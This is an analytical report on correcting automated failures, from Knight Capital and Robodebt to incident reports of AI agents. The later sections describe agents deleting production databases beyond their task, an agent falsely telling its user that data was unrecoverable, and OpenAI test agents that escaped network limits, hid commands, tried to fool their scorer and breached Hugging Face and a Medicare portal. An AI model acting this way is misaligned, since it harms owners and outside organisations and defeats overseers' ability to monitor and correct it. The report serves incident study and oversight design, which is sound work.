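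The exchanges chose which trades to cancel in one evening because they needed only the price and time of each trade and the names of the two firms. Explaining the crash took much longer, with preliminary findings released on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs stressed how hard it was to reconstruct even a few hours of trading.

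### New rules, and a firm that broke one

The United States already had a rule for halting the whole market, but it didn't operate that day because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), a body of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from trading firms, records that the old rule allowed no 10% halt after 2:30 p.m., so a slightly deeper fall at 2:45 p.m. would not have stopped trading either. Under the present rule, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

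Regulators also banned stub quotes and ordered a consolidated audit trail, a common record of orders and trades across the exchanges. A plan the SEC approved in 2012 sets a band around each share's recent price. Trades can't take place outside the band, and trading in the share pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. This prevents many of the trades that exchanges would otherwise have to cancel.

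Another remedy, the SEC's market access rule of November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before the orders reach an exchange, and to block any that would exceed a preset financial limit or that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers had to comply from July 2011. A year later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because it lacked such a check.

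The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's router divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, had once done this, with a counter that stopped it when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter without testing whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

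On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to fill 212 customer orders and kept trading after they were filled. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

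Senior staff noticed the positions as soon as the market opened, but the positions were accumulating in an account that also held trades from other sources, and nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any control that could stop trading. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the new positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg as well. Knight's repair came within minutes but spread the fault because the diagnosis was wrong, whereas repairs in the theoretical models went wrong because they came late.

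Few of the trades could qualify as pricing errors. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the trading, well short of the 60% threshold used in 2010. A seller has a good claim to keep the money when someone buys by mistake but at a reasonable price. Knight had to sell the shares at a loss of roughly 7% of their value. Other investors had also traded at prices that Knight's orders had distorted, and some gained while others lost.

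Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data generated false price quotes and cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

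### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide halts had their first real test under the new thresholds when the pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within a ten-day period, triggering a 15-minute halt each time.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
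| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Coordination between markets was weaker. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the central record after the halts had begun. CME halted its futures manually, about a minute after each trigger, and did not cancel any of the 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Whether a late trade was cancelled therefore depended on which exchange had handled it.

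It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed traders. The index fell further after all four, which might be expected given the bad news about the pandemic. The Working Group found that quoted prices became less volatile after trading resumed and concluded that the halts had helped without causing harm. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, an announcement by the World Federation of Exchanges, reports a similar result. Both bodies represent exchanges, and neither could observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt.

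Critics also worry that traders will rush to sell before the market closes, pushing prices toward the threshold. The Working Group saw no sign of this in 2020. On 11 March, for instance, the index fell 6.07% and then rose again without reaching the 7% threshold. In 1997, however, when the thresholds were much closer together, trading resumed for only 24 minutes before a second halt closed the market for the day. The prospect of that closure may have added to the selling. Exchanges changed the duration or thresholds of the halts in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2012 before arriving at the present rule. In 2022 the SEC approved a permanent version that requires industry-wide tests and a report after any halt.

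### Robodebt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared recipients' reported earnings with tax office figures, which often covered a whole year. When it had no better evidence, it divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the difference as an overpayment.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on a benefit with no earnings. Averaging spreads her earnings across the year's 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she appears to have failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she receives a bill for 13 × A$250 = A$3,250, although she reported everything correctly.

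Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students are especially exposed because the tax year and academic year don't coincide. He found in government data that almost nobody's earnings were completely stable, according to *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* (ANU Reporter).

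People could object, but they had to answer a letter and produce evidence of old earnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The government passed some of the debts to private collectors.

Others appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains why this didn't end the scheme. The department rejected the reasoning in such rulings but didn't appeal. An appeal would have produced a public decision, whereas first-level rulings stayed private. People who won no longer owed the money, but the department kept sending the same kind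 of bill to others, who had no way of knowing about the rulings.

People could contest a debt and win, but each ruling bound the department only for that debt. In the outline of its report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) names government lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have prevented the scheme from continuing but "did not or could not".

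Detection was not the obstacle either, since public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* adds that the scheme targeted most of its victims after early 2017, when it was already apparent that the scheme was probably illegal. The response was published by a government that had been in opposition at the time, but its figures were given to the Commission. The department dropped averaging in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. By then it had affected more than 500,000 people, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

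In 2020 the government cut to zero every debt that rested on averaging and settled a class action, which The New Daily (2023) valued at A$1.2 billion. Erasing an unpaid debt is close to a rollback, but money already collected has to be refunded, and a refund several years later doesn't undo what people went without in the meantime. Establishing who was responsible took longer still. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, appeared more than five years after the scheme ended.

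Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address the failure of the appeals. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that reach important legal conclusions, and that the department have a system for bringing such rulings to its senior officials. Staff should not pursue a debt that is under dispute unless the law expressly allows it. Where government automates decisions, it should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

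### What the exchanges had and Robodebt's victims lacked

The 2010 cancellations depended on a central record that showed the price and time of every trade and identified the two firms involved, so the exchanges knew whose accounts to correct. They also acted before most of the money had moved, since share trades then took three business days to settle. But Robodebt had good records too. The department knew whom it had billed and how much, so it could reduce many debts to zero once it decided to.

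The larger difference was who could order a correction and how many cases it covered. The exchanges were not parties to the trades, and one decision under an existing rule covered thousands of them. The tribunal could decide only the case before it, and the department that had raised the debts decided how each ruling against it affected other people's debts. If a rule set in advance had, for example, made any ruling against averaging suspend all debts calculated that way, Carney's decision would have halted them.

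Incentives also mattered. Knight was losing its own money and tried to stop within minutes. The Australian government expected to collect money, and other people bore the cost of its errors, so it had little incentive to correct them.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Each of these systems did one narrow job. Knight's child orders were messages to an exchange and, unlike subagents, could not make decisions. The 2010 selling program couldn't look for another way to sell when the E-Mini paused. An agent with the same goal might use a fund or an option that tracks the same index. Trading firms moved selling pressure between markets that afternoon, which is one reason today's halts cover shares, options and futures together. Designers of circuit breakers for agents face the same problem, but with far more possible ways around a halt.

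Exchanges can also recognise an extreme error by comparing two prices. No similar test would have identified the wholesaler's nightly job in the earlier example, because a deletion has no market price and may be what the owner wanted. The wholesaler, the grocers and their suppliers also had no shared record of what had happened and no authority that all of them had agreed to obey. US share trading had both, but its regulators still needed almost five months to explain what had happened in one afternoon.

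Agents may be easier to supervise in one respect. An automated reviewer could have read Knight's 97 e-mails in seconds, and an agent's record of its own steps might have led the technicians to the right server. But Robodebt suggests that agents' errors could be harder to correct. Its software calculated every averaged debt in the same way, so a single legal conclusion applied to all of them, and the government could identify and cancel them together. An agent that chose its own method for each recipient might make 500,000 different errors, and a ruling that one was unlawful would settle very little about the rest.

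## Incident reports: agents that damaged their owners' systems

In the best-documented accidents with AI agents, an agent deletes files or a database that its owner needed, and the owner describes the loss in public. The main victim is usually the owner, whereas Robodebt harmed people who had no say in how it worked. The owner wants to repair the damage and has the authority to try, so reversal should be easier in these cases than almost anywhere else.

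### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms, kept its data with a cloud provider called Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they reach customers. When it hit a credential mismatch, a login problem between two systems, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database.

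To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it also permitted deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command, which within nine seconds deleted the production volume, where the live customer data was stored, and its backups. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

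Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the token and the command. Crane was publicly blaming Railway, so this agreement carries more weight than either account alone. They differ on whether Crane could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that Railway offered none, while Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project but concedes that the easiest path produced one for the whole account. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token for the affected project might still have allowed the deletion.

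Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He told them he hadn't given it access and the agent had found it, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. For anyone trying to practise least privilege, an agent's permissions therefore include every password it can find on the machine where it runs.

Crane noticed quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

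On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway's staff restored the data from these backups in about an hour. If so, most of the two- to three-day delay came before the restoration began. The data came back too late to help the rental firms on Saturday.

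At the time, Railway held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake. Commands sent directly by a program skipped that wait, so the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour wait to both routes and also delayed the deletion of attached backups.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform on which people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app there. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when the agent had been instructed to change nothing. The agent could already change the live database while working on the app, so it didn't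 need to search for a password. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones, according to SFist (2025).

The agent falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described how to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. The software writer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson confirms that checkpoints reversed the deletion and says the company has since made the agent search Replit's documentation to give users more accurate information. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore himself.

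In the part of its apology that Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent also made the doubtful claim that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was nine days old. A model generates such an apology in answer to a question, so an auditor would do better to start from the log of commands. The "written confession" that Crane published needs similar caution. It quotes a rule against destructive git commands, which act on the stored versions of a program's code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, so on a strict reading the rule may not have covered the deletion.

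### A television season, October 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared from the server of its production company, Mastiff. Anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. They put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

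TV4 disputes this. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports its statements through the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

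An employee giving an agent too much access would also be a human factor, but TV4's statement explicitly rules out AI, and Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous. Nobody has published a log or said what task the agent was supposed to have. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents but better evidence about backups, because both sides agree that the edit is gone and that the editors must start again from the surviving raw footage.

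### A law professor's files, November 2026

According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (2026), William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. It had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but had not corrected it. Claude asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should try again through the browser.

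Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, as NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* (2026) reports. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) notes that the agent told him about the deletion before he noticed it. That probably saved time, since a teacher might not open notes from 2023 for months. The agent also named the service that still had the files, unlike Replit's agent, which gave its user false information about recovery.

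### Did recovery depend on a separate copy?

| Case and task | Access used | What disappeared | When someone noticed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: routine work in staging | Token from an unrelated file | Live database and its backups | Within ten minutes | All data, from Railway's off-site copies |
| Replit: building an app, then a freeze | Agent's existing access to the live database | Live database | On the ninth day of the project | The database, from Replit's checkpoints |
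| Television season: task unknown, agent's role disputed | Reportedly, the production server | Finished edit | Some weeks before the premiere | None of the edit, because the backup failed |
| Baude: updating page numbers | His files | Syllabus and a year of notes | After lunch, from the agent's message | All files, from Dropbox's version history |

The table fits the idea that recovery depends on a copy outside the agent's reach rather than on oversight of the agent. All three recoveries used a copy that the deletion had left intact, and the television edit was lost because no such copy existed. Crane was watching closely enough to respond within minutes, but that would have achieved little without Railway's disaster backups. The same holds when no agent is involved. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted a large Australian fund's data, including the copies in its other regions, and the fund recovered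 using a backup held with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

Some of these copies were more clearly outside the agent's reach than others. PocketOS had no access to Railway's disaster backups, so a token from its account was unlikely to open them. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* makes clear that Replit's checkpoints belonged to the same platform as the agent and the database. Baude's agent offered to attempt the restoration, so it may have had access to Dropbox. The Replit and Dropbox copies survived the particular command that the agent used, but they might not have survived an agent that searched for more things to delete, as the PocketOS agent searched for a token.

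A surviving copy also doesn't help a customer who can't access it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer used the same command to delete the wrong one of two volumes, then asked whether Railway had any snapshot left (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer didn't answer, and Railway's software later marked the request as solved. If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for every customer, it probably had a copy of this database too.

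Crane's complaint had spread widely on social media, while this request had drawn one reply on a support forum. The attention may explain why Railway searched harder for Crane's data, although the published accounts don't establish that. Neither customer could cite a procedure that required Railway to check its disaster backups or answer by a deadline, which is why Crane asked for published recovery times. He got his data back without any process that would meet the definition of contestation, and other customers can't rely on the same treatment.

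Railway's backups also protect against fewer accidents than the PocketOS story suggests. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad cited that story when asking Railway to restore tables that a command inside the database had destroyed. The reply pinned as the solution explained that the safeguards cover deleted volumes, and this volume was intact but had lost its contents. Similarly, muckenhammer-create learned in *Production Data Loss* (May 2026) that the 48-hour wait for deleting a volume does not apply to wiping one. An agent that emptied a database without deleting its volume could therefore cause a permanent loss. Reversing individual commands requires either an earlier backup or transactional undo, which records each change so that software can reverse it.

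Recovery also depends on how soon the owner notices the damage. Losing a whole database is hard to miss, and 48 hours is long enough for an owner who notices at once. The wholesaler in the earlier example might not have looked at its merged delivery records for two weeks. By then a copy kept for 48 hours would have expired, and newer backups would have contained the damaged records. Detection probably matters much more for faults that are easy to miss than these four cases suggest.

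The cases show even less about whether oversight prevents damage. When a reviewer stops a deletion, there is no accident to report, so a collection of accidents includes only the times when oversight failed or was absent. The cases do show that written instructions are a weak form of oversight, since neither Lemkin's freeze nor Crane's project rules stopped their agents. Neither man had set up a block that the agent couldn't override, which is a different kind of control.

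### How far to trust the reports

Most information about these incidents comes from the people involved. Crane wrote his account while his customers were still in trouble, and it isn't fully consistent. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive and later complains that the chief executive hasn't responded publicly. Railway had a reputation to repair, and in his article Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools. He claims that an agent can't go rogue through it because the set of tools is fixed, but he cites no test, and a fixed set can still include a harmful tool.

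Later summaries don't add independent evidence, and some add mistakes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. It is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery. The 30-hour figure may come from Crane's complaint about how long he had waited for an answer, since his customers were already working again, with gaps, when he wrote the complaint. The AI Incident Database reprints Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the date of the deletion as "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday.

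Disputed cases can come to be accepted in the same way. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* included TV4's denial. In November, its article on Baude listed the television season among earlier agent accidents without the denial. A researcher who counted incidents from such lists would include one that may not have involved an agent.

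The press also chooses stories for their appeal. Baude's post drew more than two million views, though he lost nothing permanently. Firms have little reason to publicise an incident if they restored the database, and may have strong reasons not to if they lost it permanently. The recovery rate among reported cases may therefore be higher or lower than the true rate.

Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting these incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, and Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian. The cases may all be real, but a longer and more alarming list helps the company's sales, so its criteria for including a case need checking. Even a perfect list would not give the risk per task, because nobody has counted the runs in which agents caused no damage. Researchers can count both outcomes in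 laboratory replications.

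## Incident reports: agents that acted on other organisations

Crane and Baude knew whose agent had deleted their files, and both could begin repairs themselves. An organisation that someone else's agent has entered may not know an agent was involved, and the logs needed to explain the intrusion belong to another company. In 2026, agents that AI developers and research firms were training or testing left their test environments and entered or probed other organisations' systems. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the developers, though victims, independent researchers and the Australian parliament have added important details.

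### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face is a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of its live systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves. At that point, the company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It had worked out that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used or who was running it.

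An AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face then had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, and it reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the usual days. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 actions inside its systems over roughly two and a half days.

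Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked it because the log contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A smaller victim without the hardware or staff to do this might have taken much longer to find out what had happened.

Accounts date OpenAI's detection of the incident to either 19 or 20 July, and its technical report of 26 August shows that it made a different discovery on each day. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. Agents read 956 stored secrets between that alert and 17:37, when staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.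 Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with an intruder in its own systems, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It made the connection nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI told the public about the connection on 21 July.

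### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were communicating through a shared server. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

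After the agents' activity made the server fail, responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt server into service the next day. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered.

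The monitoring tool therefore worked three weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. People who saw one piece of the problem at a time misjudged it. Like Knight Capital's repair in 2012, the July rebuild was quick and rested on an incomplete diagnosis. Responders repaired the server, but the agents had not changed. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the next message board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board existed. The habit could have survived in the model after that board was gone.

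Stopping the earlier runs also did not delete the keys and code that their agents had left in storage. On 19 July, agents running a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

### How three people audited 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine what the agents had done and why. Their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

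The investigators had two main records. The first was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as a message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, which the investigators reassembled, leaving about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning text it produced. The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from one agent to the next. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

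OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that roughly 1,200 had used the board and about 700 of these had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators had AI agents read them instead, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript. Safety filters interfered with this work, as they had at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could switch them off for the investigators.

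The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face without making clear it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the reading agents had lied but isn't confident it would have noticed. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* predicts this problem of shared mistakes for automated reviewers, and the investigators had little choice but to accept it.

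METR also tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one, always in small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts of this kind it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. METR also could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

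The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

### What the investigators could not examine

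OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. METR could therefore establish what the agents did, but OpenAI has given the only account of the decisions to continue testing in June and July.

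OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text and limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

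A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and said investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader added that the law should compel companies that refuse this after sufficiently severe incidents. METR itself has called for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that these could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

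### Repairs, pauses and new alarms

Hugging Face had done much of its repair work before it knew whose agents had broken in. It closed the weakness they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to the police. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down work on the model family behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it.

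Some of the harm could not be reversed. A stolen key becomes useless once its owner replaces it, but the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and parts of private datasets. Hugging Face still has the originals, so it has nothing to restore, but it can't verify that every copy has been deleted. The incident also affected others, because the agents had used individual users' credentials and run programs inside an application that a customer of another company had put online.

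OpenAI then expanded a system in which AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the alert is severe, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is an easy test because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the same attack.

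In a harder case on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found other cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the agent had failed to get the information it was looking for, and this was mistakenly taken to mean that it had never got past the restrictions.

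In July, OpenAI took eleven days to notice agents that had reached the internet, so 15 minutes is a large improvement. The decision to stop improved much less. In Liu's terms for public institutions, OpenAI shortened the time until a problem became visible but not the time from a verified signal to a response. It paused training of its most advanced models, promised not to resume training the model involved, and added a second, independent block on the route the agent had used.

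### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, after the portal had refused it some information. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

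Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion in a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
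| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute are told | 93 |

It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so a count in local time is one day shorter. Either way, OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 30 days before it told the victim. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said staff had seen the matter as technical and so looked for a technical contact.

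Services Australia's own checks had not revealed the intrusion. The portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, as the Prime Minister pointed out, but nobody at the agency acted on those refusals. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that without OpenAI's e-mail the breach might never have been discovered. Services Australia therefore depended on OpenAI, the party responsible, both to discover the harm and to describe it. The agency did search its logs afterwards to check OpenAI's description, but most victims could not do the same.

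Early reassurances were too confident. When the government announced the breach in late September, the Deputy Prime Minister said the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, in at least five federal and state websites.

On 18 September, the breached agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The public learned who had known what, and when, only because a senator requested the government's side of the correspondence, which the government tabled on 23 November. METR's terms had excluded this kind of evidence in the Hugging Face case.

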